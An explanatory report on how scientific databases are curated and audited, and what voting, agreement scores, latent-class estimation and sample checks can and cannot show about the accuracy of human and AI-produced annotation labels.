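# Crowdsourced curation of scientific databases and what its quality control implies for AI-assisted annotation of training data

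## How scientific databases are curated and where AI enters

Scientific databases gather the findings of published research into structured records that people and programs can search. Some store data that researchers deposit directly, such as gene sequences. Many others depend on curation, in which someone reads published papers and enters their findings in fixed fields, with a citation for each entry. BRENDA, an enzyme database that began in Germany in 1987, holds about 5.8 million data points from 173,164 references (Hauenstein, Jeske and colleagues, 2025, *BRENDA in 2026*). *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of full-time professional biological literature curators at roughly 100 to 200 worldwide.

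Language models have begun to do some of the work, so this report uses "annotator" for any person or model that assigns a label or extracts a value. A curator is an annotator trained in the rules of one database. In AI-assisted annotation, a model proposes, makes or checks the labels, with or without human review.

### From a paper to a record

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. One number biochemists measure for them is the Michaelis constant (Km), which is the concentration of the starting substance, or substrate, at which the reaction runs at half its maximum speed. Suppose a laboratory reports that enzyme X has a Km of 50 micromolar (μM) for substrate Z. Turning that sentence into a database record takes several decisions, and any of them can be wrong.

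Curation begins with finding relevant papers. *Community curation in PomBase* (Lock, Harris and colleagues, 2020) describes how a program at PomBase, the fission yeast database, searches PubMed every day for the organism's names. Staff then read the abstracts and set aside reviews, methods papers and papers on the wrong species. Most of the literature is irrelevant to any given database. Wood and colleagues cite an estimate that at most 2–3% of PubMed is suitable for manual curation in UniProtKB, the main protein database. A curator soon notices an unsuitable paper that got through, but nothing in the database shows that the search missed a relevant one, although later searches may recover it.

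Curators next identify the protein that a paper describes. One protein may have several names, and proteins in several species may share a name, so curators link each mention to a unique identifier in a reference database. Authors often give them little help. Wittig, Rey and colleagues, in *Challenges for an enzymatic reaction kinetics database*, found that fewer than half of publications used EC numbers, the standard codes for the reactions that enzymes catalyse. Even when authors supply an identifier, it may be the wrong one. Wei, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the dark matter*, point out that authors may cite the standard form of a protein when they tested a mutant or a shortened version, so the record assigns the measurement to the wrong molecule.

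The curator also chooses a controlled term, usually from an ontology, a standard vocabulary whose terms have defined relations to one another. Authors write "V", "Vm", "Vmax" or "maximum velocity" for the same quantity, and the ontology gives all of them one code. The choice is harder with the Gene Ontology, the common vocabulary for what genes do, which has more than 40,000 terms. Lock and colleagues mention an author who knew the experiment well but did not know PomBase's convention, and so chose a term for the cell's response to low oxygen where PomBase's curators would have recorded a change in gene expression.

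Even copying a number can introduce a large error. The Greek μ in "50 μM" resembles an m, and a curator who misreads it enters 50 millimolar, which is a thousand times too high. Text-recognition software often makes the same mistake on scanned pages. The wrong value may not look odd, because the Km values that Wei and colleagues collected span ten orders of magnitude.

Km also changes with temperature, acidity and the composition of the solution, so the record needs the experimental conditions, which authors tend to scatter across text, tables and supplements. Sometimes they leave details out, and a curator can then copy the paper accurately and still end up with a defective record. In *An empirical analysis of enzyme function reporting for experimental reproducibility*, Halling, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2018) examined 11 papers from two leading journals and found none that gave every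 detail critical to repeating the work. One paper had figures showing kinetic constants without units, and another listed an ingredient as "mM ascorbic acid" without the number.

The type of evidence and the citation come last. Many databases use standard evidence codes, for instance to mark a gene's function as inferred from what happens in a mutant. A wrong code can make an indirect inference look like a direct measurement, and a wrong citation sends anyone checking the entry to the wrong paper.

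*Improved insights into the SABIO-RK database via visualization* (Dudaš, Wittig and colleagues, 2023) explains that curators at SABIO-RK, a German database of reaction kinetics, check each entry against the original publication but do not judge whether the measurement was sound. In this kind of curation, an error is a mismatch between an entry and its source, so two entries for the same enzyme under the same conditions can differ widely and both be correct.

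### Who does the curating

Professionals have traditionally curated scientific databases. BRENDA's curators work through about 60 data fields. Scripts regularly flag possible errors in the records, and an expert compares each flagged entry with the paper before changing it.

PomBase has asked authors to curate their own papers since 2012. An email links them to Canto, an online tool that guides them through the genes in the paper, the terms that describe each result and the supporting evidence. A professional curator then checks the submission and often works with the author to extend it. The response rate rose from 18% in 2013 to 50% in early 2019, and *Engaging the scientific community in high-quality biocuration* (Raciti, Coort and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak of 57%. Other databases ask authors to do less, perhaps only to flag which genes and kinds of data a paper contains, and a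 few journals require some curation for publication.

Open wikis let people contribute without an invitation. Anyone can register as an author at WikiPathways, a collection of diagrams of biological processes. Each edit carries its author's name, and at least one other curator reviews it.

A different approach divides the work into tasks small enough for volunteers or paid workers with no background in the field. *Crowdsourcing and curation* (Hirschman, Fort et al., 2016) describes experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, that paid six or seven cents a task. In one experiment, software highlighted a gene and a mutation in an abstract, and workers judged whether the two belonged together. Workers had to pass a short qualifying test, and up to five of them judged each pair. The experimenters also mixed in control items with known answers to decide how much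 weight to give each worker's judgements.

Student programmes fall between crowdsourcing and professional curation. In CACAO, undergraduate teams from different colleges compete to write Gene Ontology annotations, with a public leaderboard and chocolate bars as prizes. At Plant Reactome, a database of plant pathways, students start with spreadsheets and move to professional software as they gain experience.

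These arrangements save less expert time than one might hope. Raciti and colleagues report on a workshop of 18 databases, journals and literature services, where professional curators remained central to quality assurance in every case. Outside help moves curators from reading papers to checking others' readings of them, and there are still only a couple of hundred curators.

### How people check and score the work

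In expert review, a specialist checks entries that others made, before or after publication. Redundant annotation uses cheaper labour instead. Several annotators label the same item, and someone combines their answers, most simply by majority vote. Comparing the answers also gives inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same answer for the same item. Researchers often correct this figure for chance, because two people who answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins would agree about half the time.

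Agreement measures whether annotators give the same answers, which can still be wrong. Measuring correctness requires a gold standard, a set of answers that everyone agrees to treat as correct. Wei and colleagues made one by re-curating 223 papers that BRENDA had already covered. Annotators also produce the gold standard, so it can contain mistakes, and where it does, correct answers are marked wrong.

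The comparison gives two scores, precision and recall. Precision is the share of extracted entries that are correct. Recall is the number of correct entries divided by the number that should have been extracted. Suppose a paper contains ten Km values and an annotator enters eight, two of them with the wrong number. Precision is six out of eight, or 75%, and recall is six out of ten, or 60%. A reviewer can find the two wrong numbers by comparing the eight entries with the paper. To find the two missing values, the reviewer has to reread the whole paper, which is most of the work of curating it.

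An experimenter can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes by inserting known ones, called planted errors, and counting how many the reviewers find. In redundant annotation, several people annotate the same item and the majority answer is kept. This works when five annotators each slip on a different value, because the other four outvote each mistake. But if a smudged μ looks like an m, all five may enter the same wrong unit. Errors that annotators make on the same items more often than chance would produce are called correlated errors, and voting does not remove them.

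### Why results from pictures need not carry over to papers

In the more common form of citizen science, volunteers classify images by looking at a galaxy or an animal in a photograph and picking from a short menu. The picture contains everything they need, and every picture gets an answer. In a paper, the evidence for a single record may be spread across a table, its footnote and a methods section ten pages earlier. The answer may be one of tens of thousands of terms, or any numerical value. Nobody knows beforehand how many facts the paper contains, so annotators can disagree about whether there is anything to enter. Five votes on whether a galaxy is spiral or elliptical are easy to interpret, but it is much less clear what to do when three annotators extract a value and two extract nothing.

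Skill at one task transfers poorly even to similar tasks. Hirschman and colleagues contrast the ESP game, whose players tagged 350,000 images using ordinary knowledge, with Phrase Detectives, a game about language. Phrase Detectives players matched the reference answers about 84% of the time when deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. On a similar task, recognising that "the postman" describes Jon in "Jon, the postman, delivered the letter", their agreement with the reference answers was close to zero, probably because the tutorial had concentrated on the other task. Neither task is curation, but the gap suggests that accuracy figures from galaxy classification may not apply to curation.

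The Mechanical Turk experiments avoided this difficulty by replacing reading with a task like picture sorting, in which workers see a highlighted pair and answer a question about it. Voting works for a task like this. But software chooses which pairs workers see, so if it misses a gene, no worker can notice the omission.

### Four roles for AI

The most cautious use of a model is pre-filled annotation, in which the model proposes entries and people correct them. UniProt staff are experimenting with language models that draft annotations, which authors would then verify. GOFlowLLM, a system for papers on microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate genes), follows the Gene Ontology's decision flowcharts and shows curators its proposed term, its reasoning and the supporting passage. Wood and colleagues report that it processed 6,996 papers in under 57 hours and produced 1,826 candidate annotations.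 Curators could decide on most of them without opening the original article, which cut their time by an estimated 80%. But this meant they mostly judged passages the model had selected, so they could easily have missed a contradicting sentence elsewhere in the paper.

A model can also extract data without human review. Wei and colleagues' EnzyExtract took 218,095 enzyme entries from 137,892 papers, using automatic filters instead of a reviewer. One filter searched each paper for the numbers the model had returned and discarded the output if too many were missing. This is a sensible test for invented values, but it would not catch a real number attached to the wrong enzyme. The developers acknowledge that expert-level accuracy still requires manual curation. Wood and colleagues know of no case in which the core biological databases have added AI-extracted data without human oversight, so such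 data has so far gone into separate collections.

In a third role, the model annotates the same items as people, so its answers can be included in a vote or an agreement score. *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (2026) reports a comparison in which language-model agents, given a workspace like a trained curator's, described the same anatomical traits as human curators. By measures of similarity in meaning, the agents differed from the curators about as much as the curators differed from one another.

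Finally, a model can check entries made by people or models. LitSumm, a system that summarises the literature on RNA molecules, has a language model check each summary against its source sentences and rewrite those that fail. The pass rate rises from about 85% at the first attempt to 97% after up to four rewrites. These rates come from the model's own checks, so only an independent check can show how many of the passing summaries are correct.

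### From records to training labels

Training labels are the answers attached to the examples from which a model learns, and curated databases contain many of them. For a model that predicts Km, each example is a protein sequence paired with the structure of a substrate, and the label is the value a curator copied from a paper. Developers hold back some of the records as a test set for scoring the finished model, so database entries also determine which predictions count as correct. Wood and colleagues call the curated databases "the definitive ground truth" for training and benchmarking AI in the life sciences.

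Records go through some cleaning before they become training data. *Multimodal Protein Language Models for Enzyme Kinetic Parameters* (2026) uses a collection from BRENDA and SABIO-RK that began with 75,149 Km entries. The collection's compilers excluded proteins without an unambiguous UniProt identifier and substrates they could not identify chemically. These steps check the identities of the protein and substrate but not the Km value, so a Km that is a thousand times too high passes if both are clearly identified.

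Automatic extraction further shortens the path from published papers to training data. Wei and colleagues retrained three existing predictors of enzyme speed on 36,980 EnzyExtract entries and tested them on another 7,396. The predictors improved on their original scores. But because the training and test labels came from the same source, a systematic extraction error would appear in both, and a model would score better by learning to reproduce it.

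Curators developed their checks with human mistakes in mind. If a tired curator misreads a unit, a colleague reading the same page will often get it right. A model's misreading can repeat wherever the same notation occurs. In the validation of EnzyExtract, misread scientific notation in a single paper produced twenty values that were wrong by a factor of a thousand. A second copy of the model might well have produced the same twenty values. Which AI errors, then, would redundant annotation, agreement measures and expert review catch?

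## What agreement between annotators can and cannot prove

Voting, agreement scores and expert review all work best when annotators make different mistakes, and we can calculate with simple arithmetic how much less effective they are when annotators make the same ones.

### Majority votes

Suppose five annotators answer a yes-no question about a paper, such as whether a highlighted enzyme acts on a highlighted substrate. If each is right 80% of the time and they make mistakes independently, at least three of the five will be right on 94.2% of items, so a majority vote will be too. With fifteen such annotators, the majority would be right on 99.6%. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces this reasoning to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which holds that the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as voters are added, provided they are independent and each does better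 than chance.

Now suppose 10% of the items mislead every annotator in the same way, as a smudged μ might. If each annotator still scores 80% overall, each must score about 89% on the other items. The majority vote is then right on 98.8% of those items and wrong on all the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy is 89.0%. Adding annotators can bring the 98.8% closer to 100%, but overall accuracy can't exceed 90%.

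One in six of the second group's unanimous answers is wrong, compared with about one in a thousand when errors are independent. Someone who saw only the answers would probably still prefer the second group, because its members agree more often. Any two of them agree on 82% of items, against 68% in the independent group, and their votes are unanimous on about 60% of items instead of 33%.

### The effective number of annotators

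Statisticians can express this loss as a smaller number of independent annotators. Score each annotator 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let ρ be the correlation between two annotators' scores across items. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If one score has variance σ², the average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. When every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average rises to (σ²/n) × (1 + (n−1)ρ), because each score moves with the n−1 others. A smaller group of independent annotators would give the same variance, and its size is

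n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

Kohli credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish (1965). Ten annotators with an error correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent annotators. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more cannot raise the figure above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Kohli's nine language models, with an average error correlation of 0.39, were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

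The same limit applies when one model answers the same question repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the model with the most strongly correlated answers, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

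The formula describes how errors average out, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that it gives an exact ratio of variances only when all the annotators' error scores vary equally. It also does not predict how often the majority will be right. Suppose three of the five annotators are copies of one another and the other two are independent, all with 80% accuracy. The three copies win every vote, so the majority is right 80% of the time. Yet the average error correlation is only 0.3, lower than in the group that erred on the same 10% of items.

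| Five annotators, each 80% accurate | Average agreement between two | Average error correlation | Effective number | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 68% | 0 | 5 | 94.2% |
| 10% of items mislead everyone | 82% | 0.44 | 1.8 | 89.0% |
| Three copies and two independent | 78% | 0.30 | 2.3 | 80.0% |

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same kind of reversal with panels of language models. When a small group of models shared a weakness, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. A single correlation figure is therefore a poor guide to whether a vote is reliable, and one also has to know which annotators share errors.

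### Agreement scores

When a question has one right answer, disagreement between two annotators proves that at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of such questions, their average error rate must be at least 10%. Their agreement on the other 80% sets no upper limit on that rate, since they could both be wrong on any of those questions.

Raw agreement also looks high when one answer is much more common than the rest. *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a panel that judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of observers agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases. Two observers who each called a random 80% of cases appropriate would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Without knowing how often the panel chose each answer, a reader cannot tell whether its members agreed more than they would have by chance.

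Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 sentences and each marks 50 as reporting a Km. They agree on 950 sentences, or 95%. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is 0.045/0.095, or about 0.47. If each had marked half the sentences instead, the same 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90.

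The low score reflects a real problem. The two annotators marked only 25 sentences in common, which is half of what each of them marked. For a database that stores only the marked sentences, that overlap matters much more than their agreement on the 925 that neither marked. The labels as a whole could still be good, since the annotators' average accuracy is 97.5% if every shared answer is right. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives a more extreme case, in which 90% agreement on a label that covers 95% of items produces a kappa slightly below zero.

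Kappa adds little to raw agreement when annotators copy numbers. Two people who picked Km values at random would almost never choose the same one, so the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is close to zero and kappa nearly equals raw agreement. If two curators both enter 47.3, the match is unlikely to be chance. Either the paper gives 47.3 or something led both of them to the same mistake.

Passonneau and Carpenter give the extreme hypothetical case of shared mistakes, in which two annotators answer every yes-no question wrong and so agree 100% of the time. They also describe a real case, from a project where one of them helped mark up names in news text. Annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names, and each shared omission counted as agreement. The same problem can arise in curation, because when two people both miss a value in a supplementary table, there is no disagreement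 to investigate.

Two copies of a deterministic model agree on every item because they always return the same output for the same input. Observed agreement is 1, and kappa is (1 − p_e)/(1 − p_e), which is also 1 as long as the model uses more than one label. Both scores are the same whether the model is right 99% of the time or 9%. In the effective-number formula, the copies have ρ = 1 and count as one annotator. Changing the prompt or adding randomness will make them disagree sometimes, but a lower kappa does not show that the remaining errors are independent.

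### Estimating reliability without a gold standard

A majority vote gives careless annotators the same weight as careful ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Their example was patient records, where several doctors may take the same history and record it differently.

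Annotators can be graded without an answer key by using how often they agree with each other. Suppose that annotators A, B and C answer yes-no questions, do better than guessing, and err independently, each being equally likely to err whether the correct answer is yes or no. A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Each result is the product of two numbers, one for each annotator in the pair, and each annotator's number is twice their accuracy minus 1. Multiplying A's two results and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which is the square of A's number. That number is therefore 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

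The Dawid–Skene method extends this idea to any number of annotators and labels, and to annotators who confuse some labels more than others. It works by repeated estimation:

1. Start with a provisional answer for each item, usually from the votes. If two of three annotators chose "yes", treat "yes" as two-thirds likely.
2. Use the provisional answers to build an error table for each annotator, showing how often that person gives each label when the true answer is "yes" and when it is "no". Estimate how common each true answer is.
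3. Work out each item's answer again. For each possible answer, multiply how common it is by each annotator's probability of giving the label they gave, then scale the results to add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", can overrule a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, label 1 is correct for 20% of items and label 2 for 80%. Two annotators give an item label 1 and a third gives it label 2. If label 1 is correct, the probabilities of their three choices are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. If label 2 is correct, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8, because the first two annotators are unreliable and often mistake label 2 for label 1. Multiplying these by how common each label is gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for label 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for label 2. Label 2 is therefore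 89% likely to be correct, although it lost the vote two to one.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to labels from crowd workers who chose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, with up to 25 workers on each sentence. It produced confident answers for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had low agreement. It also cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method to researchers who use several models as annotators and suspect that each has its own biases.

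All of this depends on the errors being independent given the true answer, meaning that knowing one annotator got an item wrong must not make it more likely that another did. Suppose A is still right 90% of the time, but B and C are replaced with two copies of a model that is right 70% of the time. The copies agree with each other on every item, and A agrees with them on 66%. The same calculation now gives the copies an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 66%. The full Dawid–Skene procedure has the same best-fitting solution. Because independent annotators could agree on everything only if they never erred, the method treats the copies' answers as the truth and counts each of A's disagreements with them as an error.

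*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can happen with less extreme dependence. The paper describes simulations of five tests for a disease on 500 patients. One test, modelled on a laboratory culture, gave negative results for 99% of healthy people, and its errors were unrelated to the others'. The other four resembled one another and tended to miss the same infected patients. An analysis that assumed independence classified many of those patients as healthy, so the culture test's positive results for them looked like false positives. The analysis underestimated the culture test's accuracy on healthy people, and the 95% intervals contained the true figure in only 8% of the simulated datasets. A careful curator who contradicts several similar models would be in the same position as the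 culture test. Even so, assuming independence did better than treating the imperfect culture test as a gold standard.

Even when each annotator's true accuracy is known, combining their votes as if they were independent can give the wrong answer. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct an example with three models, two of which share training data and usually vote alike. On one item those two split, and the third model sides with the one that votes yes. Assuming independence gives "yes" a probability of 97%. But this pattern of votes is 25 times as likely when the answer is no, so the correct probability is 4%. They also prove that in some cases where every voter does better than chance, a method that assumes independence keeps making a fixed share of errors however many voters it has.

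Statisticians can build dependence into the model, and Keddie and colleagues recommend doing so even when dependence is only suspected, because the estimates lose little precision. But the analyst needs to know which tests depend on each other, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains. The votes alone may not show this. Two copies of a mediocre model agree with each other as fully as two perfect annotators do, so the only way to tell them apart is to check their answers against the papers they annotated. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted answers to measure shared mistakes before choosing a voting rule.

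### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Two reviewers who check the same entries can estimate how many errors they both missed from the overlap in what they found. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second reviewer's 15, or two-thirds. If the first reviewer also found about two-thirds of all the errors, there are about 30 in total. Together the reviewers found 25, so they both missed about five.

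In general, if the reviewers find a and b errors with c in common, the estimated total is ab/c. Biologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in the next catch are marked. The mathematician George Pólya proposed the formula for proofreading in 1975. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proves that for independent proofreaders with fixed detection rates, the percentage error of the estimate tends to shrink towards zero as the number of mistakes grows. The estimate is less steady when the counts are small. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, compared several versions in simulated software inspections and preferred a correction by Chapman, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. In this example it gives 29.5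 instead of 30.

The estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of error. If the database also contains ten misread units that neither reviewer can recognise, the true total is 40, but the three counts don't change and the formula still gives 30.

Even reviewers who work separately can underestimate how many errors they missed, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose there are 30 easy errors, of which each reviewer finds 80%, and 30 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. On average, each reviewer finds 27 errors, and about 19.5 of them are on both lists. The estimated total is 27 × 27 / 19.5, or about 37, but the true number is 60. The reviewers would conclude that they had missed about three errors when they had missed more than 25. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that conclusions from a model with one fixed detection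 rate can be extremely misleading if some misprints are harder to spot. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the model was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial.

The estimate of what remains can also be too high. This happens if one reviewer concentrates on tables and the other on the main text, because their lists will overlap little. But two reviewers with similar training and the same instructions are more likely to share strengths and weaknesses, which makes the estimate too low.

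An experimenter who plants errors knows the true total and can check the formula against it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents and had AI models look for them. The model that had written the material and a model from another company each reviewed it once, and together they found 56.7% of the errors, or about 85. Song reports a 41% overlap between their finds. If both models found the same 41% of those 85 errors, the formula would give an estimate of at most 103, well short of 150.

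Without planted errors, nobody can count what every reviewer missed. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions about which papers belonged in a literature review. It covered 316 papers confirmed as relevant, but a paper could be confirmed only if at least one of the original workflows had proposed it. Seven of the 316 each appeared in only one set of decisions, always one made by people. A comparison between models alone would not have revealed those seven papers.

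### What a random sample can certify

Checking a random sample of facts against the papers requires no assumption about how the annotators' errors are related. Suppose a checker finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen facts. If 1% of the database were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct facts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but the rate could still be just under that. In a database the size of BRENDA, 1% would be about 58,000 errors.

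*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for this calculation to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. A checker would need to find no errors in 3,000 facts to bring that limit down to 0.1%. If a sample does contain errors, the true rate could be lower or higher than the observed one. Three errors in 300 facts, an observed rate of 1%, are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 3%.

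The rule assumes that the checker draws each fact separately. It is quicker to open 15 papers and check 20 facts in each, but errors cluster within papers, as EnzyExtract's twenty misread values did. The effective-number formula also applies here, with ρ now the correlation between errors in the same paper. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 facts count as 300/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 29 separate ones, and finding no errors is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%.

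An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one part of the database. If 2% of the entries come from scanned papers, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if all six are correct, the error rate among the scans could still be nearly 40%. A checker who suspects a particular type of source has to draw a separate sample from it. In agreement studies, two people typically annotate a small part of a collection and one person does the rest. Passonneau and Carpenter make the related complaint that researchers have paid little attention to whether the shared part is representative.

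Checking a sample also doesn't measure how many errors the checker misses. If the checker notices only 80% of errors, and all errors are equally easy to notice, then finding none in 300 facts puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.25% instead of 1%. If the checker is a model that misreads μ in the same way as the model that made the entries, it will miss those errors however large the sample is.

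Checking a sample of entries can measure precision but not recall. To measure recall, a checker has to draw a random sample of papers and read each one in full.

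## Audits of finished databases against the papers they cite

Most published audits of curated databases measure precision. An auditor samples entries, opens the paper each one cites and checks whether the paper supports the entry. The error rates range from under 2% to 45%, and much of the difference comes from what each auditor counted as an error.

### Ten errors in 633 facts

*Curation accuracy of model organism databases* (Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues, 2014) audited EcoCyc, a database on the bacterium *E. coli*, and the Candida Genome Database (CGD), which covers a group of yeasts. To reduce bias, the people who checked each database worked for institutions other than the one that developed it. EcoCyc's curators helped check CGD, and a CGD curator helped check EcoCyc.

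A web service picked a gene at random. A validator chose up to five facts from that gene's page, such as an enzyme's Km for a particular substrate, and recorded whether each fact appeared in the paper cited for it. Four validators checked 358 facts from EcoCyc, and another four checked 275 from CGD.

The validators reported 21 errors. Curators re-examined each one and changed the verdict where the validator agreed, which left 10 errors, five in each database. That is 1.40% of the EcoCyc facts, 1.82% of the CGD facts and 1.58% overall. In seven of the rejected cases, the validator had apparently overlooked something in the paper. In the other four, the fact was correct but the entry cited the wrong paper or left one out. Keseler and colleagues did not count these four because they would not lead a user to a false scientific conclusion. Including them would raise the overall error rate to 2.2%.

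Expert validators therefore make mistakes too, and about a third of the errors they reported here were their own. Rechecking the reported errors could only lower the count, because nobody reread the 612 facts that the validators had passed. A validator who overlooks a fact in a paper may also accept one that the paper doesn't quite support. If the validators caught 80% of the errors, the error rate in the sample was about 2%. Planted errors would have shown what share the validators caught, but the study didn't include any.

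The sample was also small. Keseler and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by drawing 10,000 artificial samples from their results, keeping each gene's facts together. The 95% intervals were 0.28% to 2.79% for EcoCyc and 0.36% to 3.64% for CGD, so the audit can't show which database is more accurate.

Few of the errors that the study describes were clerical. One EcoCyc curator credited the protein ArtQ with a transport activity that only the whole protein complex could have, and used an evidence code for experimental proof. Another recorded the wrong cellular location for an enzyme after failing to connect the description of its activity in one section of a paper with the evidence identifying the protein in a different section. A third relied on a confusingly worded summary and missed the figure that contradicted it. Someone else annotating the same paper could easily have misread that summary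 too, so redundant annotation might not have caught the error.

The design misses several kinds of error. Validators looked only at facts already in the database, so they could not find omissions. They also passed entries that were true but too general, such as a broad Gene Ontology term where the paper supported a narrower one, and findings that later research had overturned, as long as the cited paper reported them. *Expert curation in UniProtKB* describes how three publications led curators to completely re-annotate the protein SIRT5 in human and mouse. An audit of the old entry against the papers it cited could have passed it. The validators also chose which facts to check, and Keseler and colleagues note that people may pick the kinds of data they know best.

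### Waiting for users to report errors

Both databases have links on their web pages for reporting mistakes. EcoCyc receives about one report every two months, and CGD receives one or two a year.

BindingDB, which records how strongly small molecules bind to proteins, has 2.9 million measurements and receives fewer than ten error reports a year. Liu, Hwang and colleagues (2024) call this encouraging in *BindingDB in 2024*, but if only 0.1% of the measurements were wrong, users reporting ten errors a year would need 290 years to report all 2,900. BindingDB also invited authors for several years to check its version of their data, but stopped because almost nobody replied. Even researchers who find errors may not report them. *Expert curation in UniProtKB* mentions a team that published its discovery of errors in two entries without first telling the database.

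### The dispute over protein interactions

Several databases record which proteins bind to one another, and researchers use these records to judge the results of large-scale experiments. Cusick, Yu and colleagues (2009) tested how reliable the records were in *Literature-curated protein interaction datasets*. They drew 100 yeast interactions, each supported by a single paper, from BioGRID, one of the largest of these databases. Two curators read each paper independently, and a third settled the few conflicts. The curators judged that 35 of the interactions did not appear in the cited paper. Another 40 did appear, but no second method in the paper confirmed them. The team rejected 72 of 160 single-paper interactions (45%) for human proteins and 10.7% of records for the plant *Arabidopsis*.

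Some of these errors were clear. In one yeast record, the paper reported an interaction involving a protein called Swc3, but two genes shared that name and the database had linked the interaction to the wrong one.

Salwinski, Licata and colleagues replied later in 2009 in *Recurated protein interaction datasets*. According to Keseler and colleagues' summary of the exchange, the reply corrected "significant analytical errors" in the first estimates. The corrected error rates were 3–9%, averaging 3.8% (22 errors in 574 records).

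The scoring rules that Cusick and colleagues published help explain how the rates could differ so much. A curator could follow the database's own policy, copy the paper faithfully and still be marked wrong. For human interactions, a record failed if either protein came from another species, yet at least one database had routinely listed results from other animals under the matching human proteins. A record also failed if the paper showed two proteins in the same complex but not in direct contact.

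What an audit counts affects its error rate too. Cusick and colleagues also checked 188 human interactions that databases had attributed to two or more papers each. They rejected 38% of the links between an interaction and a paper, but only 8.5% of the interactions were left with no supporting paper.

Differences in policy explain less about the yeast figure, because a score of zero there meant that the interaction was not in the paper. But about a third of the single-paper yeast interactions came from papers that each reported 100 or more interactions. The evidence for one of these interactions may be a single row in a long supplementary table, and a checker who misses that row will mark a correct record as wrong, much as Keseler's validators did.

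Both sides had a stake in the answer. Several of Cusick's co-authors had produced large-scale experimental maps of protein interactions, and their article argued that such maps could be better than curated data. Salwinski had helped build one of the databases under criticism.

An earlier check of the same yeast collection also supports the lower figure. Reguly, Breitkreutz and colleagues, who curated the collection for *Comprehensive curation and analysis of global interaction networks in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2006), re-examined 4,111 of its interactions one by one. They found and corrected curation errors in about 4%. If 35% of the single-paper interactions had been wrong, the error rate for the whole collection would have been at least 26%, because these interactions made up about three-quarters of it. The 4% could be too low, since the curators were checking their own work and took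 the 4,111 from an existing network instead of drawing them at random. But these weaknesses would have to have left a great many errors uncounted to explain the difference between 4% and 26%.

If the corrected figures are right, the two curators who rescored the yeast interactions for Cusick and colleagues agreed on many wrong verdicts. They worked independently, but used the same five questions and scoring scale.

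In *New insights into protein-protein interaction data lead to increased estimates*, Sambourg and Thierry-Mieg (2010) still used the high estimate of 35% to calculate that yeast has at least 37,600 direct protein interactions. They noted that other researchers disputed the estimate and that, if 35% was too high, their total was too low.

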